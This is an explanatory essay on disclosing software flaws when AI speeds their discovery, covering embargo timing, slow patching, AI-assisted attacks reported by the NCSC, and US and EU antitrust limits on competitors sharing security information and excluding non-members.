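A finished fix can reveal a flaw before any user can install it. Developers often repair the newest copy of their code first and carry the change into released versions later. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) discusses Nisimi's search for fixes that were never carried over. Bressers says that looking for these missing fixes used to be very hard and is now very easy. An attacker who finds one can use the repair as a guide to a flaw that the released version still contains.

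Installing patches takes even longer. When PHP's patches came out, VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 ran versions that no longer receive updates, and only 85,000 ran the latest releases available before the patches. VirusTotal did not establish which of these systems were vulnerable, but Talos, Cisco's security research group, estimated that about half of the vulnerable ones might never be patched. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the credit rating agency Moody's found that even flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch.

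Most AI-assisted attackers, too, rely on old weaknesses. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine automated hacking tools, built for authorised security tests, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

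The agency found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and concluded that organisations could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen by following established good practice. An embargo does little to protect a server whose owner never installed last year's patch, so on this evidence much of the harm from AI-assisted attacks is beyond what disclosure coalitions can prevent.

The finding describes what ordinary attackers did in the autumn, and it may not hold as models get stronger. On 1 December the NCSC wrote that AI had taken "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The institute had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch in hours. Few can patch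 that quickly today, and those that can still depend on a patch being available.

### What could speed things up

The formula favours shorter embargoes, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* presents the company's policy as a step towards a framework for the pace and scale of AI findings. But a patch may not be ready by the deadline. If PHP had kept to CERT/CC's normal 45 days, the details would have come out on 25 September, nearly four weeks before the fix, even though engineers were already working on it full time. However, PHP would have had a strong claim to an extension.

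A more workable rule would give the people writing the fix the time they need, up to a firm limit, and then start a separate period of a week or two for everyone else. Openwall's 14-day maximum already works much like this. If someone else finds and reports the same flaw, both periods should be shortened.

Pooled checking saves maintainers from reading the same report many times. Before Akrites, its founding members scanned the same libraries separately, filed duplicate reports and sometimes shipped conflicting patches, according to a security executive quoted by ReversingLabs. But the benefit is limited. If 30 percent of Anthropic's reports duplicated someone else's, removing them would cut arrivals from 149 a week to about 104, still more than four times the number of weekly repairs. A pool also collects thousands of unpatched flaws in one place, which makes it an attractive target.

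Akrites also plans to use AI-written patches. These should work well for a flaw like the one in Alder's router, where the fix is a length check and a test can confirm it. PHP's memory flaw required a choice between several possible fixes, and the team could not decide which users to inconvenience. At PHP, AI helps to validate reports and group those with a common cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. AI patches would therefore clear the easier flaws first and leave maintainers with a smaller backlog of harder ones.

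The PHP Foundation makes a good case for paying maintainers, saying that without its funding it could not have put several people on the flaw full time, eventually working through weekends. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues more broadly that funders should pay for testing, decisions and maintenance as well as audits. But the Foundation also blames the team's consensus rule, which the team has begun replacing with majority decisions, so money alone would not have been enough. Volunteers also care how the money arrives. A critic whom Yves-Alexis (2026) quoted on Openwall's public list complained that maintainers had lacked financial support for 20 years and that the Linux Foundation was now offering to take over their projects instead.

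Maintainers could also release fixes in batches, so that users install one update instead of twenty. This makes sense for related flaws, and PHP fixed its two together. But while a finished patch waits for others, someone else may rediscover the flaw it fixes. If twenty fixes each wait two extra weeks and r is 5%, the expected number of rediscoveries is 20 × 0.05 × 2 = 2, and the chance of at least one is about 86 percent. Batches therefore suit minor flaws, but the patch for a severe flaw should go out as soon as it is ready.

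### Few members or many

The large number of flaws AI finds seems at first to favour small groups. When others are likely to find a flaw soon, a quick fix is the best protection, and a few experts can usually agree on one faster than forty companies. Handling many flaws also makes leaks routine. If a coalition runs a hundred four-week embargoes with ten members each, and r is 5%, about 24 will fail early. One careless or compromised member may expose dozens of flaws at once, and a small firm that receives hundreds of secret notices may not have time to act on any of them.

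The argument for wide early notice is that it helps firms install fixes sooner. The attacks the NCSC saw succeeded mainly because defenders had left known weaknesses open. A hosting company that can update its servers on the day a fix is released protects thousands of customers who would otherwise get it late. Because attackers start soon after a release, a few days of preparation matter more than they used to.

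Under the formula, adding one member with a 0.2% weekly chance of leaking cuts the chance that a four-week embargo holds by 0.8 percent, whatever r is. Each extra week now cuts that chance by about 7 percent, compared with 2.3 percent when r was 0.3%. Adding a firm that delays the release by a week therefore does about as much harm as adding nine firms that keep to the date. Alder can tell Elm about the flaw in their shared library at little risk, but waiting for Elm to finish would be too risky.

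A leak also does less damage once a patch exists. When the PHP flaw leaked, the developers were already packaging the fix and could release it the next day. A leak in August would have left every user exposed for weeks. This is a reason to keep the group small while the fix is in progress and make it much larger for the last few days. PHP's troubles came in those last days, when a leak does the least harm but members most need clear rules against shipping early.

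Some notice can go to everyone without revealing the flaw. After the leak, PHP announced when its patches would arrive, and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, told organisations to prepare to install them at once or to isolate systems that could not be patched. If PHP had chosen to announce the date a few days earlier, firms of Elm's size could have had staff ready without joining anything. But attackers would also have learned that PHP had a serious flaw and could have used AI tools to search for it, which is a reason to give such warnings only days ahead.

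## When competitors may share security information

Antitrust law is more lenient about sharing information on the flaw than about the other steps in fixing it together. But competitors can break Section 1 of the Sherman Act by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price, so the router makers need to know which subjects to avoid in their meetings. US guidance comes from a few court decisions, two letters and a statement from the antitrust agencies, and an exemption that Congress passed in 2015, which expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

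### How exchanging facts can restrain trade

Suppose Alder is considering a secret discount for some large customers. The discount would add $1,000 a week to its profit until the other four router makers noticed. They would then cut their own prices, which would cost Alder $200 a week for the rest of the year. If they take ten weeks to notice, Alder gains $10,000 and then loses $8,400 over the remaining 42 weeks, so the discount is profitable.

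Now suppose the five sales managers phone each other every Friday to confirm what they are charging. If Alder cut its price, the others would notice after one week, so Alder would gain $1,000 and lose $10,200. It therefore keeps its price where it is. The others face the same trade-off, so prices stay high although nobody has promised anything.

The Supreme Court ruled against a similar practice in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969). The 18 defendants made about 90 percent of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern United States. When one of them asked a competitor what it had last charged a particular customer, the competitor would answer and expect the same in return. The Court found a violation even though the defendants had not agreed to stick to any price and prices were falling. Buyers saw the boxes as interchangeable and chose by price, so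 a seller who knew a competitor's price tended to match it instead of guessing and bidding lower. The companies had an understanding that each would answer when asked, and the Court treated that as an agreement.

*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) made the rule less strict. The government had prosecuted plasterboard makers who phoned each other to check the prices they were offering particular customers. The Court said that such exchanges are not automatically illegal and can make a market more efficient. It told judges to look above all at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, with current prices being the most dangerous kind to exchange. It also held that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent. An engineer who describes a memory error in good faith is therefore very unlikely to be a criminal defendant, though a company can lose a civil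 case without proof of intent.

*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) shows which details matter when competitors share information. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies that shared data on what they paid managers, professionals and technical staff. She claimed that the exchange itself kept pay down, because the companies employed most such staff in the industry. She did not need to allege that they had agreed on salaries. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. It considered how recent the data were, whether they could be traced to particular firms or jobs, and whether the public could see them. Sharing is safest when the data are old, averaged and public.

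A report of a security flaw fails all three of these tests. Alder's report is hours old, names one product and one line of code, and is secret. It is still acceptable because knowing about the flaw does not help Birch notice a discount any sooner.

The distinction is less clear when a flaw has commercial consequences. The fix for Meltdown slowed down computers with Intel processors, and AMD had reason to expect this before Intel's customers did. If Alder says that a fix will halve the speed of its cheapest router, Birch's engineers may need to know, because the same fix could slow down Birch's routers. Birch's sales staff have no such need, and could use the news to set prices before customers hear about the slowdown. The simplest precaution is to send engineers to the meeting and forbid them to pass such details to colleagues in sales.

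### Two letters and a statement

The Justice Department first considered the question in 2000. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for the electricity industry, wanted its members to exchange security best practices and details of vulnerabilities, including reports of attacks as they happened. According to the Department of Justice (2000), the proposal was meant to reduce the risks created as energy companies and their suppliers became more interconnected and computerised.

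On 2 October 2000, the Department of Justice announced that it would not challenge a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to exchange security information (*Justice Department Approves Information Exchange Proposed by the Electric Power Research Institute*, 2000). It was important that the exchange was limited to physical and computer security, and that EPRI's rules banned discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. The department also accepted that cheaper protection could benefit consumers. The ban on discussing purchasing matters because utilities buy equipment from the same suppliers. If they moved from discussing a flaw in one supplier's product to agreeing to stop buying from that supplier, they would risk a boycott claim.

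In April 2014 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission extended this reasoning to all industries. In a joint statement, they denied that antitrust is "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They wrote that threat information is typically very technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. They would judge an exchange under the rule of reason, considering whether it makes networks safer and more efficient and what kind of information the firms share, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies' Joint Policy Statements* (2014). The agencies also reaffirmed the EPRI letter, which was by then over a decade old.

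The first test of the statement came six months later. CyberPoint, a security company, had built TruSTAR, a platform where members could report attacks anonymously. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Will Not Challenge Cyber Security Data Sharing Platform* (2014), members would share data on threats and incidents and develop remedies together. The Justice Department again said it would not challenge the arrangement. Members were sharing technical data, and the platform's rules barred prices, costs and similar information.

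These precedents help Alder with sharing information but much less with coordinating the release of fixes. EPRI's members were mostly users of the equipment they discussed, and TruSTAR's members were potential victims of the attacks they reported. Neither group was made up of competing vendors deciding together when to fix their own products. Anonymity is also hard to keep when firms are discussing a flaw in a particular company's router.

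### What a business review letter can do

A firm that wants a business review letter must submit its plan to the department in writing before it starts. The department can request more documents, then say that it does not intend to sue, say that it might, or decline to answer. It publishes the request and its reply, and it keeps the right to change its mind. However, the department says in its regulation that it has never brought a criminal case against anyone who disclosed everything when asking for a letter. The FTC offers similar guidance through advisory opinions.

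The process suits a standing organisation better than a single emergency. Akrites or Athena could describe its rules on membership, secrecy and release dates and ask the department about them all at once, but five router makers with an unpatched flaw could not wait for an answer. The facts in the letter also have to remain true, so a coalition that gets approval for sharing technical reports and later starts discussing product plans can no longer rely on it.

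In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published answers from its panel of antitrust experts on whether AI companies need special treatment to cooperate on safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance, and some suggested business review letters. One expert stressed that replies should be prompt, and opposed a general exemption because industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a letter would suit the question well but wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

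### The missing guidelines

For 24 years companies could also consult the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines explained how officials would analyse joint projects and included a safety zone for most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying that newer court decisions and technologies had made them out of date. The FTC's vote was three to two. In 2023 the agencies had also withdrawn health care guidance that lawyers in many industries used as a rule of thumb for surveys. It favoured surveys run by a third party, with data more than three months old from at least five firms.

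In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry into new guidance. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission and voted against withdrawing the guidelines in 2024, said that the previous administration had withdrawn them "entirely out of spite and resentment". The agencies took comments until 24 April and asked specifically about information and data sharing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them on 1 July as still revising the guidelines, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

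The gap hardly affects the exchange of flaw reports, because the agencies did not withdraw their 2014 statement on cybersecurity. It matters more for a coalition's other work, such as pooling engineers, agreeing on dates and choosing members. But the old safety zone would have been little use to a group like Akrites, whose members include the three largest cloud companies.

### The 2015 exemption, element by element

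Congress went further than the agencies in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA). The act's antitrust exemption is in the U.S. Code section *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, which sets conditions on who may share, what they may share and why.

The exemption applies to "2 or more private entities". The U.S. Code defines a private entity as any person or private organisation, including non-profits, and their employees. The definition also includes state or local government bodies that provide utilities such as water or power. An individual researcher, a volunteer software project and a router maker therefore all qualify. The definition excludes foreign powers, meaning foreign governments and organisations under their direction and control, so sharing with a state-run company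 abroad may fall outside the exemption.

The firms may share a *cyber threat indicator* or a *defensive measure*. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several listed things, including a security vulnerability and a way of exploiting one. The word "necessary" excludes details such as how many sales Alder expects to lose, which it does not need to give to describe the memory error. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of a software publisher that shares a vulnerability it has found in its own product. A defensive measure is a technique, device or other action that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. It cannot damage or break into another party's system without consent.

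Besides sharing information, firms may help each other prevent, investigate or reduce a cybersecurity threat. This would cover a Cedar engineer who spends a week adapting the fix to Dogwood's older routers, and probably much of what engineers on loan to Akrites do. The Act defines a threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm a system. A flaw is not itself an action, but repairing it helps prevent one, so firms should not have to wait for an attack before helping each other.

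The purpose of sharing must be to protect a system, or the information in it, from a threat or vulnerability. The text does not cover firms with mixed motives. Birch, for example, may join the group both to protect its customers and to learn how strong Alder's engineering is. A court would probably look at what the firms exchanged, since a description of a flaw serves a security purpose whatever else Birch hopes to learn.

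Firms must also protect the information against unauthorised access, remove personal details unrelated to the threat, and respect lawful restrictions that the sender places on its use.

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotting, or exchanging price or cost information, customer lists or information about "future competitive planning". But courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over information that a firm shares or receives within the rules. This protection is much stronger than that of a business review letter, which binds only the Justice Department. The exemption also covers the FTC's own statute and state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law, so it protects sharing within the Act against all four kinds of plaintiff.

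Under the Act, sharing information with one firm gives no other firm, including Elm, a right to it, and nobody has a duty to warn. A firm can keep quiet about a flaw without liability under the Act. However, the Act expressly does not permit boycotting, so a group that agrees to shut Elm out has to defend that agreement under ordinary antitrust law.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was already in force during the Spectre embargo, so antitrust law gave Intel little reason not to tell DigitalOcean about the flaws in 2017. The Act also exempts information that firms share with the federal government from public records laws, so Intel could have warned US-CERT without exposing its report to a records request. Intel was separately concerned about leaks, which the Act does not prevent.

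### A joint patch and an agreed date

A joint patch fits the exemption well. It removes a known vulnerability from a system, which is close to the Act's definition of a defensive measure, and work on the code counts as help. If the four members write the length check together and test it on one another's routers, they are doing what Congress wanted to encourage.

Competitors that share security information could still go too far. Suppose a flaw is in a remote management feature, and the quickest fix is to turn the feature off. An agreement to disable it until a proper repair is ready looks like mitigation. But if the firms agree never to offer the feature again, even though some customers would pay for a safer version, they are agreeing on what to sell, and they would struggle to explain why security required it.

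It is harder to tell whether the Act protects a condition on the publication date. Alder might send its report on the condition that nobody releases a fix before 1 March. The Act requires recipients to obey "otherwise lawful restrictions" from the sender, so Birch could argue that the Act required it to wait. But a court must first decide whether the condition would be legal without the Act. If the condition breaks antitrust law, the Act does not make it legal.

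The text gives even less support to a promise that all the members make to each other. The exemption covers exchanging information and providing help, and a firm that holds back a finished patch does neither in the usual sense. The members could argue that waiting is a form of help, because an early patch from Cedar would show attackers how to break into Dogwood's routers. This argument is sensible, but courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so the members should assume that their date has no special protection and design it to pass the rule of reason.

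Competing vendors can coordinate when they release patches by letting an outsider choose the date. When Project Zero or CERT/CC sets a publication deadline, each vendor can decide for itself to be ready by then, without promising its competitors anything. An outside coordinator can also ask each vendor privately when its patch will be ready and then propose one date to all of them, so that no vendor learns how far behind another is. Accepting that date would probably still count as an agreement, but to a date that a neutral party chose for security reasons. Vendors can strengthen their case under antitrust law by leaving each firm free to release early if attackers start using the flaw.

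### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. On 12 November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 in the bill that reopened the federal government, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It lapsed again for a few days until 3 February, when President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026, retroactive to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The extension changed only the expiry date, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* notes. In September, a stopgap funding bill extended the Act to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

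Few politicians oppose the law itself, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has held up a long-term renewal. He told Roll Call that he would support one if Congress added a ban on government attempts to restrict speech on social media (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the agency that has the same initials. Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the law to 2035, one of which would also have covered the first lapse. A House committee unanimously approved a similar extension in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by October.

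Supporters are now trying to renew the law through the annual defence bill. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups asked the bill's negotiators on 1 November to include a ten-year renewal, arguing that AI has made it urgent for defenders to share information quickly. The House version includes the renewal and the Senate version does not. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also want a simple extension. The law was still due to expire as of 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and there was no sign of a renewal in early December.

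If the Act lapses, exchanges made before the deadline keep their protection, but new ones are covered only by the rule of reason and the 2014 statement. Alder could still lawfully describe the flaw to Birch on 12 December, but if someone sued, it would have to defend the exchange on its merits instead of getting a prompt dismissal under the Act. Defending a claim for triple damages that way can be expensive even for a company that wins.

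Experts differ on how much a lapse would hurt. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that firms may become less willing to share and that the market for some security services may collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. His experience is probably the better guide to established groups, whose members know each other and already have lawyers' approval. But both lapses were short, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if Congress let the law expire permanently.

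The Act's definitions are also dated. The Congressional Research Service points out that they do not mention AI or explicitly cover devices at the edge of a network, such as home routers. This probably won't hurt Alder, since the Act defines a vulnerability as an attribute of any hardware or software that could help defeat a security control. Daniel wants Congress to renew the current text for a few years and update it for AI in the meantime. Some lawmakers also want to extend the Act's approach to safety risks from AI models themselves.

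### Sorting one meeting's agenda

Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood meet while the Act is in force, with an agenda drafted without legal advice. In this table, "protected" means the 2015 exemption probably applies, and "lawful, unprotected" means the firms would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law if sued.

| Agenda item | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alder explains the memory error and how to trigger it | Protected | Describes a vulnerability |
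| Birch hands round a draft patch and test results | Protected | A defensive measure |
| Cedar's engineer helps Dogwood adapt the patch | Protected | Help with preventing an attack |
| Members compare how they organise their security teams | Mostly lawful, unprotected | Best practice, but not tied to a particular threat |
| Members agree to release on 1 March | Probably lawful, unprotected | A restraint on timing, which needs a security reason |
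| Members compare what they pay security engineers | Risky | Resembles the exchange in *Todd v. Exxon* |
| Members compare what the repair will cost per router | Risky | The Act excludes cost information |
| Members pool lists of their largest customers, to warn them first | Risky | The Act excludes customer lists |
| Cedar says when its next router will launch | Risky | Future competitive planning |
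| Members agree to charge for patches on old models | Illegal | Price-fixing |
| Members agree not to tell Elm | Risky | The Act does not permit boycotting |

Most of the risky items have a safer version that serves the same security purpose. Each member can warn its own customers using a notice the group wrote. Cedar can say that the affected model will get a patch without mentioning its replacement. If the repair needs an expensive part, the members can discuss whether the part works and leave the price to each firm's purchasing staff.

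When competitors compare their security teams, a harmless topic can quickly become a risky one. Staff numbers lead naturally to budgets, and budgets to salaries, which the oil companies in *Todd* exchanged. A written agenda helps, as does a lawyer who can stop the discussion. The members should also keep minutes, because a record of four engineers discussing memory errors is good evidence that they discussed nothing else. Since the minutes would describe an unpatched flaw, they need the same security as the flaw report.

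### How EU law differs

A US exemption does not protect a coalition from European law, and two of Akrites' founding members, Ericsson and Vodafone, are based in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between firms that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. It applies to companies based anywhere if their conduct affects competition in the EU, and the European Commission can fine violators up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

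Article 101 also bans *concerted practices*, a kind of coordination that falls short of an agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), a case about mobile phone operators who had discussed payments to their dealers, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough. When a firm receives sensitive information from a competitor and stays in the market, courts presume that it will use the information. If Cedar mentions its autumn prices at the flaw meeting and Birch says nothing, Birch may have broken the law too. Birch should object at once and make sure that the minutes record the objection.

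The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on exchanging information. Much as in *Todd*, it matters how old, detailed and public the data are. The guidelines treat some exchanges as restrictive by their nature, without proof of any effect, including exchanges of pricing intentions, future sales, and future product characteristics that matter to consumers. Details of a memory error don't fall into these categories, but news that a patch will slow next year's routers might count as a future product characteristic. The guidelines suggest giving sensitive data to a *clean team*, a small group of staff who have no part in commercial decisions. For Birch, that would mean letting only its security engineers see how the patch affects speed.

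An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3) if it brings efficiencies or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves real competition in the market. Alder's group could make a good case for a short embargo, since same-day patches protect the people who own the routers. Indispensability would be the hardest condition to meet, because a regulator could ask why the members needed until 1 March if every patch was ready by 10 February.

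The EU has no equivalent of the 2015 US exemption. Its 2022 NIS2 directive encourages companies in critical sectors to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but they must still follow competition law. Firms normally have to judge for themselves whether their arrangements comply, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. The EU limits on what a coalition with European members can discuss therefore stay the same whether or not Congress renews the US law.

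## When leaving out non-members is unlawful

The 2015 Act does not cover boycotts, so a court would judge the four members' exclusion of Elm under ordinary antitrust law. It would draw mainly on five Supreme Court decisions about newspapers, gas heaters, stockbrokers, office supplies and dentists. None involved computer security, but in each an outsider complained that a group of firms had withheld something the outsider wanted, and an embargo also withholds something from outsiders.

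### News for members only

The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency that newspapers own together. In the early 1940s it had more than 1,200 members, who pooled their news. Its by-laws barred AP from serving non-members and members from passing their local news to anyone except AP, so a newspaper had to join to get any of this news.

AP's board could admit a newspaper without charge if it competed with no member. If a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members. It also had to pay 10 percent of everything AP had collected since October 1900 from members in the same city and field (morning or evening). For a new morning paper in New York, that came to $1,432,142.73.

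In *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that AP's by-laws, under which member newspapers promised not to supply news to outsiders, were illegal on their face. The Court accepted the newspapers' argument that owners may generally choose their customers, but distinguished one owner's choice from a plan among independent businesses to limit what their rivals can buy. The newspapers also argued that nobody needed AP's news because other agencies sold news, but the Court refused to require proof that AP's news was indispensable. The members had about 83 percent of the country's English-language daily circulation, and a paper without AP was likely to be at a disadvantage.

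The lower court's order, which the Supreme Court approved, let AP go on restricting membership. But members could no longer set or waive admission conditions for a competitor in their own city and field, and the by-laws had to state that AP would ignore an applicant's effect on competition. The courts declined to hold that the ban on supplying non-members was illegal by itself, and suspended it only until AP fixed its admission rules. By the same reasoning, the router makers could probably promise to keep a flaw secret from outsiders, as long as they don't also control whether a competitor may join.

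Some exclusive associations differ from AP. Kjersti Flaa, a journalist, sued the Hollywood Foreign Press Association, the group behind the Golden Globe awards, after it refused to admit her. A federal appeals court ruled against her in 2022. Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States*, a page that collects citations of the case, reproduces a passage in which the appeals court noted that AP's rules had explicitly excluded competitors and forbidden members to deal with non-members.

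### Gas, telephone wires and rebates

In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lower courts should not have dismissed a gas heater maker's case. The American Gas Association tested such products and gave a seal of approval to those that passed, and Radiant Burners had twice submitted its burner without success. According to the Court's account of the complaint, the company claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the tests had no objective standards, and that competitors influenced them. Two gas distributors then refused to supply gas for the burner, and customers would not buy a heater they could not get gas for. The Court decided only that the company's account, if true, described an illegal restraint.

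Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone wires to members of the New York Stock Exchange, because a dealer in unlisted shares needs the latest prices immediately. In February 1959 the Exchange told its members to remove the wires. It gave Silver no warning, and when he travelled to New York to ask why, officials told him the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. One of his two firms soon stopped operating.

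In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court called this a group boycott that would ordinarily be illegal per se. A 1934 statute gave the Exchange a duty to police its members' dealings, which might have excused the boycott. But the Court held that the statute could not justify a decision the Exchange had refused to explain or let Silver answer. The members were also responsible, even though they had agreed only to follow the Exchange's rules and had never decided anything about Silver, because firms that promise in advance to obey an organisation's decisions share responsibility for them.

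An appeals court later read *Silver* to mean that a group must give a member a fair hearing before expelling it. The case involved Pacific Stationery, an office supplier that belonged to a buying cooperative of about 100 retailers. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific without notice or explanation. Pacific thought they were punishing it for running a wholesale business, while the cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership.

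Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices and lost only the yearly rebate, which was about $10,000 in its last year as a member, or 0.13 percent of its $7.6 million in sales. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not illegal per se and sent the case back for review under the rule of reason. It explained that the boycotts courts condemn outright often cut rivals off from something they need to compete. The firms behind them frequently dominate the market and generally have no plausible argument that the boycott makes the market work better. To get the per se rule applied to a buying cooperative, a plaintiff must at least show that the cooperative has market power or unique access to something firms need to compete effectively.

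The Court also rejected the view that *Silver* means antitrust law itself requires joint ventures to hold hearings. Whether a venture holds a hearing does not change whether a boycott is illegal per se or an expulsion is lawful.

The last of the five cases concerned a refusal to give customers information. Dental insurers asked dentists for patients' X-rays to check whether treatment was necessary, and a group of Indiana dentists agreed to refuse. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court declined to apply the per se rule. It still condemned the agreement, without a detailed study of the market, because the dentists had together succeeded in withholding something their customers wanted. It rejected their argument that insurers might misuse the X-rays and harm patients' care.

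An embargo also keeps information from customers, such as a hospital that owns Alder's routers and would like to know about the flaw today. But the hospital gets the information and a patch within weeks, while the dentists meant to withhold X-rays indefinitely. Vendors that agreed never to tell customers which models had been vulnerable would be much closer to the dentists' position.

### What Elm would have to prove

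Elm would have to prove that the members agreed to leave it out. If Alder did not know that Elm used the library, there was no such agreement. An email in which the four members agree on the list of recipients would be good evidence of an agreement.

Market power also matters. Suppose the four members sell 90 percent of office routers, a larger share than AP's members had of newspaper circulation. A group that large can seriously harm a rival even if it controls nothing indispensable. If the members sold only 15 percent, Elm would need to show that early notice was essential and unavailable elsewhere. AI weakens this claim somewhat, because Elm can now search the library itself. But Elm would have to search all of the library's code, while the members already know which line to fix.

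The members would probably reply that Elm might leak. Under the embargo formula, this reply is much more convincing for a 30-week embargo than for a two-week one. The reply fails if the group admitted a larger firm that had leaked before. In a footnote to *Northwest*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a judge might infer a motive to harm competition if an expulsion had little to do with the group's legitimate purposes.

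The law does not require a fair procedure, but following one gives the group evidence. If the group gives Elm its reasons and considers Elm's answer, it has a record showing that it decided on security grounds, and it doesn't have to reconstruct its reasons after Elm sues. Alder can't discuss with Elm whether to tell it about a flaw without revealing that the flaw exists, so Elm has to get its hearing earlier, when it applies to join a standing group.

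Under the rule of reason, Elm must also prove harm to competition. If buyers still have four strong router makers that compete on price and quality, Elm's own lost sales may not be enough.

### A testing company against security vendors

The closest case from the security industry ended before a court heard any evidence. On 18 September 2018, NSS Labs, which tested security software and sold the results, sued the software makers CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, together with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). AMTSO was a group of vendors and testers that included NSS. NSS alleged that the vendors had agreed in February 2017 to have AMTSO adopt a testing standard and then to refuse to deal with testers that did not follow it.

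AMTSO adopted the standard in May 2018. It requires testers to show vendors their test plan in advance, which NSS said let vendors prepare their products for the test. A Symantec employee emailed AMTSO's members that Symantec would not deal with testing companies that ignored the standard.

A 2004 statute shields standards bodies from the per se rule, but only if their procedures are open and balance the interests of those affected. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the Justice Department urged the court to make AMTSO prove that it qualified, since AMTSO admitted that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department added that requiring 70 percent of the vote does not show consensus if one side has overwhelming voting power. It did not argue that the vendors had boycotted anyone.

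The judge dismissed the complaint on 13 August 2019 but let NSS revise it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, she found a plausible justification in the standard itself, which stated that a lack of proper testing protocols could waste vendors' money and distract them from critical threats. She rejected the per se claims on that basis, although other judges in the district have preferred to wait for evidence. She did not decide the question about the 2004 statute.

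NSS's other claims failed for lack of detail. The standard was voluntary, and NSS still ran tests without showing vendors its plans. The judge observed that Symantec and ESET could represent anywhere from 1 to 100 percent of the vendors that might become NSS's customers. ESET had voted against the standard.

NSS had already dropped CrowdStrike from the suit. It filed a revised complaint in October and withdrew the case on 3 December, a day before it had to answer new motions to dismiss, according to WSGR, which represented Symantec. The ruling carries little weight as precedent because it is one trial judge's view of a complaint that NSS could still amend. But it suggests that a coalition with a written security reason for its rules can often avoid the per se rule, and that Elm's lawyers should name who agreed to what and define the market before they file.

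### Singh's case against Project Glasswing

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, Madhavi Singh argued that the arrangement could break Section 1. Singh is deputy director of the Thurman Arnold Project at Yale School of Management (ProMarket, *Madhavi Singh*). She warned that the coalition, whose members she called the "AI Avengers", could become a front for an illegal cartel.

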